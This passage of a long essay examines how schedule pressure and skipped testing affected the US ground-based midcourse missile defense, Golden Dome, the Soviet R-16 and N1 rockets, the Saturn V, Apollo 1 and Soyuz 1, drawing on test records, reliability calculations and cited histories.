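| March 2002 | Prototype | Hit |
| October 2002 | Prototype | Hit |
| December 2002 | Prototype | Failed: kill vehicle did not separate |
| December 2004 | First fielded model | Did not launch |
| February 2005 | First fielded model | Did not launch |
| September 2006 | First fielded model | Hit |
| September 2007 | First fielded model | Hit |
| December 2008 | First fielded model | Hit |
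| January 2010 | Second fielded model | Missed: thruster and radar faults |
| December 2010 | Second fielded model | Missed: guidance fault |
| July 2013 | First fielded model | Failed: kill vehicle did not separate |
| June 2014 | Second fielded model | Hit |
| May 2017 | Second fielded model, upgraded | Hit, the first against a target of intercontinental range |
| March 2019 | Second fielded model | Both of two interceptors hit |
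| December 2023 | Second fielded model, upgraded | Hit |

The Missile Defense Agency (2018) counted 10 intercepts in 18 attempts, or 56 percent. That total includes the failed launch of December 2004, although the plan for that flight did not require an intercept. By 2021 the Missile Defense Agency was counting 12 in 19, apparently because it treated the two hits of March 2019 as a single attempt. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) describes the most recent hit as the program's thirteenth. Counting every interceptor separately gives 13 hits out of 21:

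- Prototypes hit with 5 of 8.
- The first fielded model hit with 3 of 6.
- The second fielded model hit with 5 of 7.

Of the 13 interceptors tested from the two fielded models, 8 hit. The standard calculation, which accounts for the failures, gives a 95 percent lower bound of about 35 percent on their reliability. The last five interceptors all hit, and counting only those would raise the lower bound to 55 percent. But that calculation leaves out the last failure and everything before it. It also treats the two interceptors of March 2019 as independent trials, although they flew minutes apart against the same target.

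Most of the failures came from more ordinary parts of the system, before the kill vehicle could try to hit a warhead in space. In five of the eight, the kill vehicle never separated from its booster, and in two of those the booster never left the ground. Of the 16 kill vehicles that did separate, 13 hit their targets, so the most ambitious part of the system has worked about four times in five.

### Two models, two sets of faults

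The first fielded model's two failed launches had simple causes: a software timing fault stopped the first, and a support arm in the silo did not swing clear on the second. But according to GAO in 2006, the agency's own auditors reported that the interceptor's design requirements were unclear and sometimes incomplete, that the contractor controlled design changes poorly, and that the interceptor's reliability and service life were uncertain. Agency officials blamed weak oversight of subcontractors and too few qualification tests, which check that a part can survive the conditions of flight.

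The agency then paused intercept attempts, moved some interceptors from deployment to ground testing, and flew one without a target in December 2005. It had skipped these steps in 2004. The December 2005 flight succeeded, as did the next three intercept attempts.

The Missile Defense Agency began installing the second model of its interceptor in 2008, more than a year before that model's first intercept test. The new model was meant mainly to replace parts that had gone out of production. The first test failed in January 2010, partly because someone at the factory had left out a small locking wire, which disabled a thruster. The second failed that December because vibration from the thrusters disturbed the guidance unit. By then the agency had received about a dozen interceptors with the same guidance unit.

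The agency stopped deliveries, redesigned the unit, and flew a corrected kill vehicle without a target in January 2013. Six months later the first model failed too. A battery fault shut down the flight computer, and the kill vehicle did not separate. From July 2013 until June 2014, the United States had about 30 interceptors on duty, although both models had failed their most recent intercept test and no test had produced a hit since December 2008.

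The agency had expected to spend $236 million demonstrating that the second model worked. By 2013, GAO put the cost of demonstrating and fixing it at more than $1.2 billion. That total includes investigations and repeat flights, so it overstates the cost of the retrofits alone. The agency would still have needed far fewer retrofits if it had held back deliveries until the first successful test.

A third kill vehicle was supposed to be easier to build and more reliable, but the agency canceled it in August 2019. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports that experts inside and outside the program had repeatedly warned about its technical risks while its cost more than tripled. The agency lost money and time, but it had not deployed any of these kill vehicles, so it had no faulty interceptors to repair.

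### Firing several interceptors at once

Because one interceptor may well miss, the operators would fire several at each warhead. Suppose each has probability p of hitting and the shots are independent. The chance that at least one of n shots hits is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.56 and four shots, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.44^4, or about 96 percent. This makes a mediocre interceptor look like an excellent defense, but the calculation holds only if the misses are independent.

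Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance of a common-cause failure that makes every shot miss. The four shots then help only in the other 90 percent of cases, so the chance of success falls from about 96 percent to about 87 percent.

| Interceptors fired | Independent shots | With a 10 percent chance of a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 73% |
| 4 | 96% | 87% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

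However many interceptors the operators fire, they cannot get above 90 percent. (One could object that the 56 percent already includes some common faults. If so, each shot succeeds about 62 percent of the time when there is no common fault, and four shots give 88 percent instead of 87.)

The 10 percent is only an illustration, but the system's interceptors have had faults in common. In December 2010 every interceptor of the second model had the same vulnerable guidance unit, so the independent-shot formula would have been badly wrong for four of them fired together. Mixing the two models would have helped, because their faults were different. Mixing them would help less against a convincing decoy, which could fool every kill vehicle.

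The 56 percent figure is also uncertain, and it includes prototypes that were never deployed. If each shot has a 35 percent chance of hitting, the lower bound for the fielded models, four independent shots have an 82 percent chance of at least one hit. The same 10 percent chance of a common fault reduces that to 74 percent.

According to GAO, a March 2003 test plan included a salvo test in fiscal year 2007, which began in October 2006, with two interceptors fired together at two targets. Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI* records that the first salvo test took place on March 25, 2019. It was easier than the planned test because there was only one target. The first interceptor struck the mock warhead, and the second struck the most threatening object left among the debris. The test showed that crews could control two interceptors in flight at once, but it provided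 little evidence of how often both would fail together. The Missile Defense Agency has never tried to intercept two long-range targets at the same time.

### The warning of 1998

A panel warned the Pentagon about these risks six years before the first interceptor went into its silo. The Pentagon had appointed the 16 civilian and retired military experts, led by former Air Force chief of staff General Larry Welch, in response to a series of failed flight tests. They reviewed four programs, including THAAD, that like this one relied on a direct collision. In February 1998 they said the pressure to deploy had led to a "rush to failure". They also saw "very high risk" in the schedule for national missile defense and wanted it restructured as soon as possible (Cerniello 1998, *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems*).

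In passages quoted by the Acronym Institute, the panel argued that urgency had led managers to accept high risks, that the resulting test failures had delayed deployment, and that the trouble came partly from misunderstanding what developmental tests are for. Government Executive's *Rush to Failure* (1998) quotes the panel's finding that the failures were in "subsystems usually considered to be low risk", typically because of poor design and fabrication and careless checks on the ground. Failures caused by a missing wire, a faulty battery and a silo arm that did not move fit that description closely.

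The warning had some effect. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 1999 the defense secretary moved the deployment goal from 2003 to 2005. The panel still considered the schedule high-risk in 2000. That August the Pentagon's test director found that the results supported further development but not deployment, since two of the three intercept attempts had failed. President Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor, who brought the date forward to 2004.

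Supporters of a quick deployment thought the panel had misunderstood the pressure. *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure* (Spring, 1998) argued that the pressure came from an urgent threat rather than from politics. The Heritage Foundation later called the panel's conclusion overstated and said Congress had been right to ignore it in 1999 when passing a law to deploy a national defense "as soon as is technologically possible". These replies mainly addressed motive, but the panel had predicted what happens when managers cut tests, which does not depend on whether their fear is justified.

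The panel was mostly right. The fielded interceptor model first hit a target in September 2006, about a year after the end of fiscal 2005, when the slower Clinton plan was supposed to deliver a working system. Speeding up deployment therefore did not produce a proven interceptor any sooner than that plan had scheduled. The Clinton plan might well have slipped too, so this does not prove that haste caused a delay.

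### A limited defense or none

The Missile Defense Agency argued that a weak defense was better than none, because in 2004 the United States had no way of stopping even one intercontinental missile. It also argued that no one could test such a system realistically, or learn to run it, until its silos, radars and control centers existed.

The first argument is stronger than the test record might suggest. If a single missile were heading for Los Angeles, a 50 percent chance of stopping it would be extremely valuable. Officials were also fairly modest in public. Rumsfeld spoke of "a very preliminary, modest capability". The main danger of a weak defense is that leaders may trust it too much and take risks they would otherwise avoid, though nobody outside the government can tell whether that happened.

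The argument for early deployment depends on there being a missile to stop, and North Korea did not test one of intercontinental range until 2017. It also depends on some reason to think the interceptor works at all, and flight tests of the deployed model gave no such reason until September 2006. It is reasonable for a government to keep an unproven interceptor on alert because it might work, but doing so does not require buying dozens more before the next test.

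The agency had some evidence for the second argument. It had first planned the Alaskan site as part of a test range, and the new launch sites and radars allowed more varied flights. Operators took part from early on. In the December 2023 test, soldiers from the unit that runs the system launched the interceptor (Cutshaw, 2023, *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*).

The Missile Defense Agency discovered the main faults in flight tests, ground tests and factory audits, none of which required interceptors on duty. It would have learned most of the same lessons by building the test range without declaring the system operational. Fielding also competed with testing for hardware and money. The Government Accountability Office found that when the agency expanded the test program after the failed launches, it paid part of the cost with funds meant for finishing a radar in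 Britain and connecting another at sea.

The agency's totals allow a rough comparison with its other interceptors. Between 2001 and 2018, the Midcourse Defense, THAAD and the Navy's Aegis system together scored 56 hits in 71 attempts. The Midcourse Defense had 9 hits in 15 attempts, or 60 percent, which leaves 47 in 56, or 84 percent, for the other two. THAAD failed its first six intercept attempts, between 1995 and 1999, and then hit its target twice. The agency put it through numerous ground and component tests before flying it again in 2005, and did not plan to field it until 2009. THAAD has since fired hundreds of interceptors in combat in the Middle East.

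THAAD and Aegis mostly face slower missiles, so part of the difference reflects an easier task. The agency also fielded the first Aegis missiles in the same hurried two years, so the programs don't divide simply into rushed and patient ones. According to GAO, the difference was that only the Midcourse Defense was still maturing its technology, completing its design and producing interceptors at the same time.

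Two decades of corrections have improved the system. In its review of fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's test office judged that the system had demonstrated the ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, when supported by the full set of radars and satellites. The office also found that testers often designed flights to demonstrate a particular new feature rather than to imitate an attack. In 2024 the Missile Defense Agency had stopped funding a computer simulation of the whole missile defense system, and the office said nobody could fully assess that wider system's effectiveness without the simulation.

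### The next interceptor

The fleet now has 44 interceptors, according to New Atlas. Northrop Grumman, which makes their boosters, described the December 2023 flight as the program's last scheduled one. In fiscal year 2025, the system's only engagement in a flight test was simulated, using data from a new radar in Alaska that was tracking a real target.

The replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles on one booster. Defense News (2024) reported that the agency wanted it in service by 2028, while Congress pressed for an earlier date. In June 2024 GAO warned that the schedule was optimistic compared with those for similar weapons, and that the agency planned to overlap design and production so that flight tests could start sooner.

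The date has since moved. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, attributes an 18-month delay to problems with the rocket motors. Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), the agency's director, gave Congress the current plan in April:

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Final design review of the complete interceptor | Late 2026 |
| Experimental flight with two kill vehicles | 2028 |
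| Start of low-rate production | 2028 |
| First two flights of the complete interceptor | 2029 |
| Delivery to the operating command | 2030 |

Production would still begin before a complete interceptor has flown, so a fault found in 2029 could mean changing units already in production. But this plan is much more cautious than the 2004 plan, because both flights come before delivery. The existing interceptors also remain in service, so a delay would not leave the country without any defense.

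### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a far larger system in January 2025. Golden Dome would add new weapons to the existing defenses, including space-based interceptors that could hit a missile soon after launch, while its engines were still burning. It would have to defend against the growing arsenals of Russia and China, not just a few North Korean missiles. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost about $175 billion and be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years for an expansive version. The estimates differ so much partly because people disagree about what the system would include.

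Some features of Golden Dome recall 2002. A president has again set the date, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in April 2026 that the program's manager, General Michael Guetlein, had received "extraordinary authorities". Funding is less certain than it was then. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported Guetlein's appeal for support in August. In November his deputy said that the program could draw on funds from an earlier spending law, so a stopgap federal budget was not slowing the work (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

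The test plan looks better than the old one in at least one respect, the frequency of tests. Collins described a "schedule-based" strategy that combines flights, ground tests and simulated cyberattacks, involves the operators, and provides a test opportunity at least every quarter. The Midcourse Defense has sometimes gone more than four years between intercept tests. Frequent tests reveal faults while there are still few units to repair, provided managers are willing to stop production when a test goes badly.

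It is less clear whether the program has the resources for this. The Pentagon's test office rejected the agency's overall test plan in December 2024 for lack of flight-test resources. Funding for a new test ship has since dealt with one of the office's main objections. The office lost much of its staff in 2025 and observed only 5 of the 22 missile defense tests and simulations it listed for fiscal year 2025.

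Golden Dome's first large tests concentrated on software and on the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). The space-based interceptors are at an earlier stage. By August, 12 competing designs had passed the first of four milestones (Edwards, *Gen. Guetlein*, 2026), and demonstration flights are planned for 2027 (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026). If the interceptors are to be part of a fully operational system by January 2029, engineers will have at most two years after the first flight to find and correct faults and put the working version into orbit. By comparison, the second model of the ground-based interceptor took more than four years to go from its first intercept test to its first hit.

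## Skipping or keeping ground tests: the R-16, N1 and Saturn V rockets

Most of the midcourse interceptor's failures began with ordinary parts. Engineers can find many such faults in ground tests if they have time. In the 1960s the Soviet Union skipped important precautions with the R-16 missile and the N1 Moon rocket. The United States kept more of them for its Moon rocket, the Saturn V.

### What each precaution can catch

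In a static firing, engineers run a rocket stage or engine on the ground while a stand holds it down. Firing one engine shows whether it starts, burns steadily and lasts long enough. Firing a complete stage also shows how the engines affect one another through shared pipes, wiring, heat and vibration. Static firings miss some faults, because a stage clamped to a stand shakes differently from one in flight and remains surrounded by air.

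Batch testing is cheaper than firing every engine. Inspectors fire a few engines from each batch and, if those work, accept the rest unfired. *Rockets and People Volume IV* (Chertok, 2011), a memoir by a senior designer at the bureau that built the N1, describes batches of six. Inspectors fired two engines, and the other four went to the rocket. This works well for finding a fault that all six share, such as a bad alloy. Inspectors are more likely to miss a mistake in a single engine, because two engines picked from six will not include the bad one two times in three. A stricter proposal, to fire four of every eight, would still have missed it half the time.

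Launch pad rules keep people away from a fueled rocket and require crews to drain it before making repairs. These rules limit how many people a fault can kill, but they do little to reveal faults.

### The R-16 fire of October 1960

The Soviet Union needed to replace the R-7, which was slow to prepare for launch. KPI, a Ukrainian technical university, puts the preparation time of the improved R-7A at more than 20 hours. The R-16 was expected to launch much faster because it burned liquids that, unlike liquid oxygen, did not boil away. These liquids were also poisonous and corrosive, and they ignited on contact with each other.

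According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, the R-16's first test launch was planned for July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, moved it up to before November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Soviet leaders wanted the missile soon because they feared the United States, but the anniversary better explains the new date.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what followed from documents and memoirs. The missile reached the Tyuratam test range, now called Baikonur, with many technical problems unsolved. The crew fueled it on October 23 and found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which managers judged acceptable. Then the serious trouble began:

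1. The crew sent a command to burst membranes in the second stage, thin barriers that kept the propellant out of the engine's pipes. Because of a faulty control panel, membranes in the first stage burst instead. The missile could now stand fueled for no more than two days.
2. Minutes later, valves on a first-stage engine fired by themselves, and a device that distributed electric current failed. The crew stopped the launch preparations to replace the parts but left the propellant in the tanks.
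3. On October 24 the crew carried out several tests and preparations at once. After one series of tests, someone left the sequencer, a switch that turned on the missile's systems in order, in its post-launch position.
4. The crew connected the onboard batteries and burst the second-stage membranes. Only one valve now kept the propellant out of that engine.
5. About 30 minutes before the planned launch, someone turned the sequencer back to zero. On the way it opened the valve. The second-stage engine lit, and its flame burned through the first-stage tank below.

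General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range, later said his team had proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, but was refused permission. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* attributes the refusal to Nedelin. There was no procedure for draining the missile, and a drained one could not be used for another launch attempt. Obeying the safety rule would have meant giving up the missile and probably the launch date.

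About 250 people were near the missile when it exploded. Nedelin was sitting 15 to 20 meters away. The Kremlin had called at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. The officers who should have cleared the pad were Nedelin's subordinates. Nedelin died in the fire. Mikhail Yangel, the missile's chief designer, survived because he had left to smoke a cigarette with colleagues, two of whom hoped to talk him into another delay.

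The official list of October 28 named 74 dead and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured later died, and searchers found two more bodies outside the launch complex, which brings the total to 92. Smithsonian Magazine reports nearly 100 deaths in addition to Nedelin's. The government announced only Nedelin's death, which it blamed on a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not report the true story until 1989.

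An investigating commission blamed the design of the control system and the managers' overconfidence. It concluded that the crew could have prevented the fire by resetting the sequencer before connecting the batteries. Earlier electrical tests had not exposed the danger, so more time for testing might not have exposed it either. Clearing the pad would have saved most of the victims even if nobody had found the fault.

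The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and better safety measures. It also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and launches resumed in November, so the pressure had hardly eased. The next R-16 flew in February 1961. The missile became a working weapon, and The Space Review reports that some were in silos from 1963.

### Why nobody fired the N1's first stage

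The N1 was meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon. Its first stage was originally designed with 24 engines but flew with 30, compared with five on the Saturn V. Sergei Korolev, the designer who had launched Sputnik, led the project from its start until his death in 1966.

A draft government decree of 1962 included a stand for firing the N1's complete first stage. Chertok writes that Korolev consented to its removal from the draft. Leonid Voskresenskiy, who worked with Korolev on testing, fought the decision. But the stage was too large to move and had to be assembled at the launch range, where a stand would have been very expensive. The decree also called for flight tests in 1965, which many of those involved already thought absurd. Korolev hoped that firing engines one at a time on existing stands would be enough.

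The engines were a further obstacle. Spinellis explains in *What can software developers learn from the Soviet Moon Landing Program?* that some of their valves worked by explosive charges and could be used only once. An engine fired on the ground could therefore never fly, and firing a complete first stage would have used up 30 engines. By contrast, Chertok reports that each Saturn engine was fired three times before flight.

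Soviet engineers were used to finding faults in flight. In a 1969 letter, Marshal Nikolay Krylov, commander of the missile forces, wrote that flight testing typically used 20 to 60 missiles before a design was reliable enough. The N1 program planned to use 12 rockets. Yuriy Mozzhorin, director of the space industry's main research institute, had warned senior officials in 1966 that finding faults in flight, as missile programs did, was the wrong method for a rocket like the N1. He argued that spending more on ground tests would reduce the total cost. Dmitriy Ustinov, who oversaw the arms industry, was furious because Mozzhorin had also told him that the official schedule was impossible.

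Engineers ground-tested the N1's upper stages more than its first stage, firing a full-scale second stage once and a third stage three times before the first launch. No N1 flew long enough to use these stages.

### Four failures

RussianSpaceWeb lists four launches, all of which failed while the first stage was still working.

| Launch | Cause of failure | Would firing the whole first stage have revealed it? |
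|---|---|---|
| February 21, 1969 | A fire damaged wiring, and the engine monitor shut everything down | Very probably |
| July 3, 1969 | An engine's oxygen pump exploded | Perhaps |
| June 27, 1971 | Exhaust gases made the rocket spin faster than its controls could correct | Probably not |
| November 23, 1972 | An engine exploded and pipes burst after a planned shutdown of the six central engines | Probably |

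On the N1's first flight, vibration broke two small pipes. Hot gas and kerosene escaped, mixed and caught fire. After 68 seconds the flames burned through the insulation on some cables, and current from the power supply leaked into the circuits of the engine monitor. The monitor registered dangerous vibrations in every engine and shut them all down.

Chertok argues that a ground firing with the real cables and power supply would have revealed much of this. He was responsible for the monitor, so he had a reason to prefer this explanation, but he admits that the monitor had flaws. The argument is convincing because the failure involved engines, pipes and wiring together, and nobody had run them together before.

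The second N1 rose about 200 meters before an engine explosion brought it down onto its launch pad, which was destroyed. The engine's makers blamed a loose metal object in the oxygen pump. A specialist from the rocket's design bureau suspected that a spinning part had shifted and scraped the pump's housing. If so, the design was at fault, and firing a full set of engines on the ground would have given the flaw 30 chances to appear. But a successful test could not have shown that the engine that exploded was sound, because each engine could be fired only once.

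This explosion broke windows six kilometers away but hurt nobody, because the range's commanders had enforced their safety rules. The explosion of the R-16, a much smaller rocket, had killed about 90 people.

Engineers then added filters and fire extinguishers, and blocked engine shutdowns for the first 50 seconds so that a failing rocket would clear the pad. On the third flight all 30 engines ran, but their combined exhaust twisted the rocket in a way nobody had predicted, and it began to break up after about 48 seconds. A static firing might well have missed this, because the stand would have held the stage still, with no air rushing past it. The fourth rocket flew for 107 seconds and failed shortly before its first stage would have finished firing. The rocket's designers and the engine's makers disagreed about whether a pump or the shock of the planned shutdown had caused the failure.

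### What spare engines add

Suppose each of the 30 engines works 99 percent of the time and the failures are independent. The chance that all 30 work is

0.99^30 = 0.74

Five engines of the same quality would all work 95 percent of the time.

The N1's designers knew this and gave the rocket spare thrust. When an engine failed, the control system switched off the one opposite to keep the rocket balanced. The first stage could lose two such pairs even at liftoff. If the rocket survives up to two failures, its chance of success is the sum of the chances of no failure, one failure and two failures:

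0.740 + 0.224 + 0.033 = 0.997

The spare engines therefore reduce the rocket's chance of failure from one in four to about three in a thousand, provided that a bad engine shuts down without damaging the rest of the rocket. Some N1 engines exploded on the test stand in less than a hundredth of a second, too fast for the monitor to react. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that one in five engine failures is an explosion that destroys the rocket.

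| Reliability of each engine | All 30 work | At most two fail | At most two fail and none explodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 99.7% | 94% |
| 98% | 55% | 98% | 88% |
| 95% | 21% | 81% | 65% |

The spare engines also depended on a monitor connected to every engine. This created a risk of common-cause failure, in which all the engines fail together and no number of spares can compensate. On the first flight, an electrical disturbance at liftoff made the monitor switch off a healthy engine and the one opposite. The rocket flew on with the remaining 28, as designed, but a minute later the monitor shut them all down at once.

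### Saturn V: all stages live from the first flight

NASA also took a shortcut in testing the Saturn V. Its engineers had normally flown a live first stage with dummy stages on top, then added the other live stages in later flights. Convair had tested Atlas in a similar way. On October 31, 1963, George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, told NASA's centers to fly the complete Saturn V from the start (Mueller, 1963, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*). He had come from a company that advised the Air Force on Minuteman, the first missile to use this all-up testing. NASA would make only two or three uncrewed flights.

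Mueller disliked testing hardware that would never fly in its final form. With all-up testing, a successful first flight would prove every stage at once. But if the first stage failed, NASA would lose the upper stages too and learn almost nothing about them. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, recalls in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that the idea sounded unrealistic to his team, which had learned from experience to avoid making more than one major change between flights.

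Like the Saturn V, the N1 flew with all its stages live from the first launch, so all-up testing cannot explain why the Saturn V worked and the N1 did not. The two programs differed in what their engineers knew before launch, because NASA had already fired the Saturn V's stages on test stands.

That launch, Apollo 4, succeeded on November 9, 1967. American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4* reports that engineers planned 4,098 measurements during the flight, about two-thirds of them on the rocket. Even a failed flight would have given them plenty of data.

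On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise because pulses in the engines' thrust matched the natural vibration of the structure, an effect engineers call pogo. Two second-stage engines then stopped early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart in orbit. NASA acknowledges that these engine failures would have prevented a mission from going to the Moon.

Static firing had missed these problems. A test stand changes how a rocket vibrates, so static firing could not reproduce the pogo. The engine trouble began in thin fuel lines that broke under vibration. On the ground, air had frozen around the cold lines and damped their movement, but space has no air to freeze. One of the two second-stage engines that shut down was healthy and stopped only because someone had crossed the wires that carried the shutdown command.

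NASA assigned more than 1,000 government and industry engineers to the pogo problem and required a fix they could test on the ground. They put helium into the first stage's oxygen lines as a cushion and tested the change in static firings. Other engineers reproduced the fuel line breaks in a vacuum chamber and strengthened the design.

In December 1968, less than two years after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA put a crew on the third Saturn V and sent it around the Moon. The rocket's flight record gave almost no statistical support for this decision. With one success in two flights, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its reliability was below 3 percent. NASA relied instead on having found the causes of the earlier failure and tested the repairs. Another uncrewed flight would have tested those repairs together, but NASA chose not to wait for one, with its lunar lander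 late and a Soviet flight around the Moon apparently close.

The flight succeeded, as did the nine later Saturn V launches with crews. Ten successes support a lower bound of 74 percent on the success rate. The ground tests are a good reason to believe the true rate was higher, but they do not show how large a risk the first Saturn V crew took.

### Money, a late start and rival bureaus

The two Moon rockets come close to a natural experiment, since both programs had the same goal at about the same time and flew complete rockets from the start. But the rockets differed in their engines as well as their ground tests. The N1's engines were more ambitious. They ran at about 150 atmospheres of pressure, compared with 70 in the Saturn V's first stage, and got more push from each kilogram of propellant.

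Money was one difference. Mozzhorin calculated in 1966 that the N1 needed an extra sum five times the cost of all the Soviet Union's other space programs combined. Chertok admits that the designers had understated the cost to avoid frightening the finance ministry. A shortage of money helps explain why they did without the test stand, but skipping it was a poor way to save money. The second launch alone destroyed a rocket and its launch pad, and the pad took at least a year to rebuild.

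The Soviet Union also started late. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* describes Korolev pressing Khrushchev to commit to a Moon landing. According to Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon*, the decision came in August 1964, three years after the American one. The late start probably best explains why the Soviet Union lost the race, since even a reliable N1 might not have been ready by July 1969. It explains less well why the rocket kept failing after the race was over.

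Many participants blamed the N1's failure on a quarrel between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of rocket engines. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, finds that later accounts repeatedly cited the quarrel, although poor management, technical limits and shortages had also troubled the project from the beginning. Glushko refused to build the large engines Korolev wanted, which would burn kerosene with liquid oxygen. Korolev turned to Nikolay Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had no experience with rocket engines and no stands to test them. Meanwhile, two other design bureaus competed for the same money with their own heavy rockets.

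These explanations mostly show why the program flew an untested first stage. A late start and a tight budget made it seem that there was too little time and money for a test stand. The quarrel led to the use of a large cluster of engines from an inexperienced supplier, and that design needed a test stand more than most.

After the first Moon landing, haste was a weaker excuse for skipping ground tests. In a 1969 letter, Krylov asked for reusable engines and ground firings of the stages that would fly. Chertok and a colleague agreed and proposed a test stand for the first stage. Their bureau chose a list of smaller repairs instead, and almost two years passed before the next launch. Kuznetsov began work on an engine that could be fired on the ground and then flown. The government canceled the Moon program in May 1974, when the fifth N1 was nearly complete and a launch was expected by the end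 of the year.

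## Flying crews on unproven spacecraft: Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The N1s flew without crews, so their failures caused expense and delays but no deaths. Both Moon programs also built new spacecraft to carry people, and the first crew of each died in early 1967. Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died on January 27 when fire broke out in Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Vladimir Komarov died on April 24 when Soyuz 1's parachutes failed during its return from orbit.

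### A rehearsal that nobody classed as hazardous

The Apollo crew were practicing a countdown about four weeks before their planned launch. Technicians had sealed them in and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the outside air pressure. Ordinary air contains about 3 pounds per square inch of oxygen, so the cabin held more than five times as much, enough to make many materials burn fiercely. The Apollo 204 Review Board, which investigated the fire for NASA, reported in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that there was combustible material close to places where a fire could start. The board never identified the ignition source for certain, but thought it was most likely an electrical arc in wiring near the cabin floor.

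The inner hatch opened inwards so that cabin pressure would hold it shut in space. The fire raised the pressure, and the crew could not have opened the hatch before the cabin burst. They lost consciousness soon afterwards and died mainly from breathing toxic gases.

According to NASA, workers outside took about five minutes to open all the hatches. The first firemen arrived after eight or nine minutes and the first doctors after about twelve. None had been standing by, because the organizations in charge had not identified the test as hazardous. NASA associated that label mainly with fueled rockets and live explosives, and this rocket's tanks were empty.

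Pure oxygen also seemed safe because NASA had flown 16 crews in oxygen-filled Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fatal fire. By itself, that record rules out only a rate of fatal fires above about one in six flights, and Apollo had a larger cabin with more wiring.

The capsule was also unfinished. When NASA took delivery, the contractor, North American Aviation, had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, and 623 more followed. Nobody knew how many items were still open when it was shipped. Before the test, NASA and contractor staff were supposed to complete and sign a list of problems that had to be solved first, but they did neither and agreed orally to go ahead. A 209-page revision of the test procedure came out the evening before, too late for people to learn it properly.

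The board concluded that the late revision had not contributed to the accident, and it did not trace the fire to any of the orders that had not been carried out. They are better evidence that managers had lost track of the capsule's condition than of what caused the deaths.

After the Apollo 1 fire, investigators lit a fire in a full-scale copy of the cabin. The test fire matched the real one "almost to a second", according to a Time writer quoted in *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site. NASA could have run this test before putting a crew inside, and it would have exposed the danger without anyone having to predict which wire would spark.

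NASA and North American then redesigned the spacecraft. They fitted a single hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and protected the wiring and coolant pipes. They filled the cabin with 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen on the pad, and burned more mock-ups to check the changes. Apollo 7 carried the next crew in October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire.

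### Three failed flights before Soyuz 1

Soviet engineers had tried to fly Soyuz three times without a crew:

- In November 1966 the spacecraft could not point itself correctly for its return and was destroyed.
- In December an aborted launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad.
- In February 1967 the spacecraft came down with a hole in its heat shield, and searchers recovered it from the bottom of a lake.

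Meanwhile, the United States had flown ten Gemini crews since the last Soviet cosmonaut went into space in March 1965. In The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, the historian Asif Siddiqi used diaries, memoirs and radio transcripts from Soyuz 1 to reconstruct what happened next. Vasily Mishin, who had taken over Korolev's design bureau in 1966, asked the specialists for each system whether to fly another uncrewed test or go straight to a crew. Most recommended a crew, but Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the improved heat shield had not been tested enough.

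On March 25 the commission that oversaw the arms industry asked whether the equipment would work. General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, said he was fully confident. Mishin had repeatedly said there should be no more doubts about the base of the spacecraft, and Kamanin added, "We believe Mishin."

On April 14 engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft due to fly. The next day Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was "not fully confident" that the whole program would succeed, but he saw no strong enough reason to object. On April 20 the chief designers confirmed that everything would be ready, and the State Commission, the body in charge of the flight, approved the launch.

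The plan was for Komarov to launch alone and for three cosmonauts to follow a day later in Soyuz 2. After the two spacecraft docked, two of the three would cross to his. Soon after he reached orbit on April 23, Komarov reported that one of his two solar panels had not opened. The other gave 12 to 14 amperes when he could point it at the sun, but the spacecraft needed 23 to 25. A sensor that used the sun and stars to determine the spacecraft's orientation had also failed, and exhaust from the thrusters disturbed another set of sensors. Managers canceled the Soyuz 2 launch.

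An automatic return failed because the spacecraft lost its orientation in the Earth's shadow and the control system blocked the engine from firing. Komarov then lined the spacecraft up by eye, switched to gyroscopes for the dark part of the orbit, and corrected the orientation by hand when he came back into daylight. He had never trained for this procedure, but it worked, and the engine fired for the required 146 seconds.

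### Why the parachutes failed

A small braking parachute was supposed to slow the capsule and then pull the main parachute out of its container. It opened but could not pull the main parachute free. When the capsule kept falling too fast, the control system released a backup, which tangled with the braking parachute still attached above it. The capsule hit the ground at about 140 kilometers an hour.

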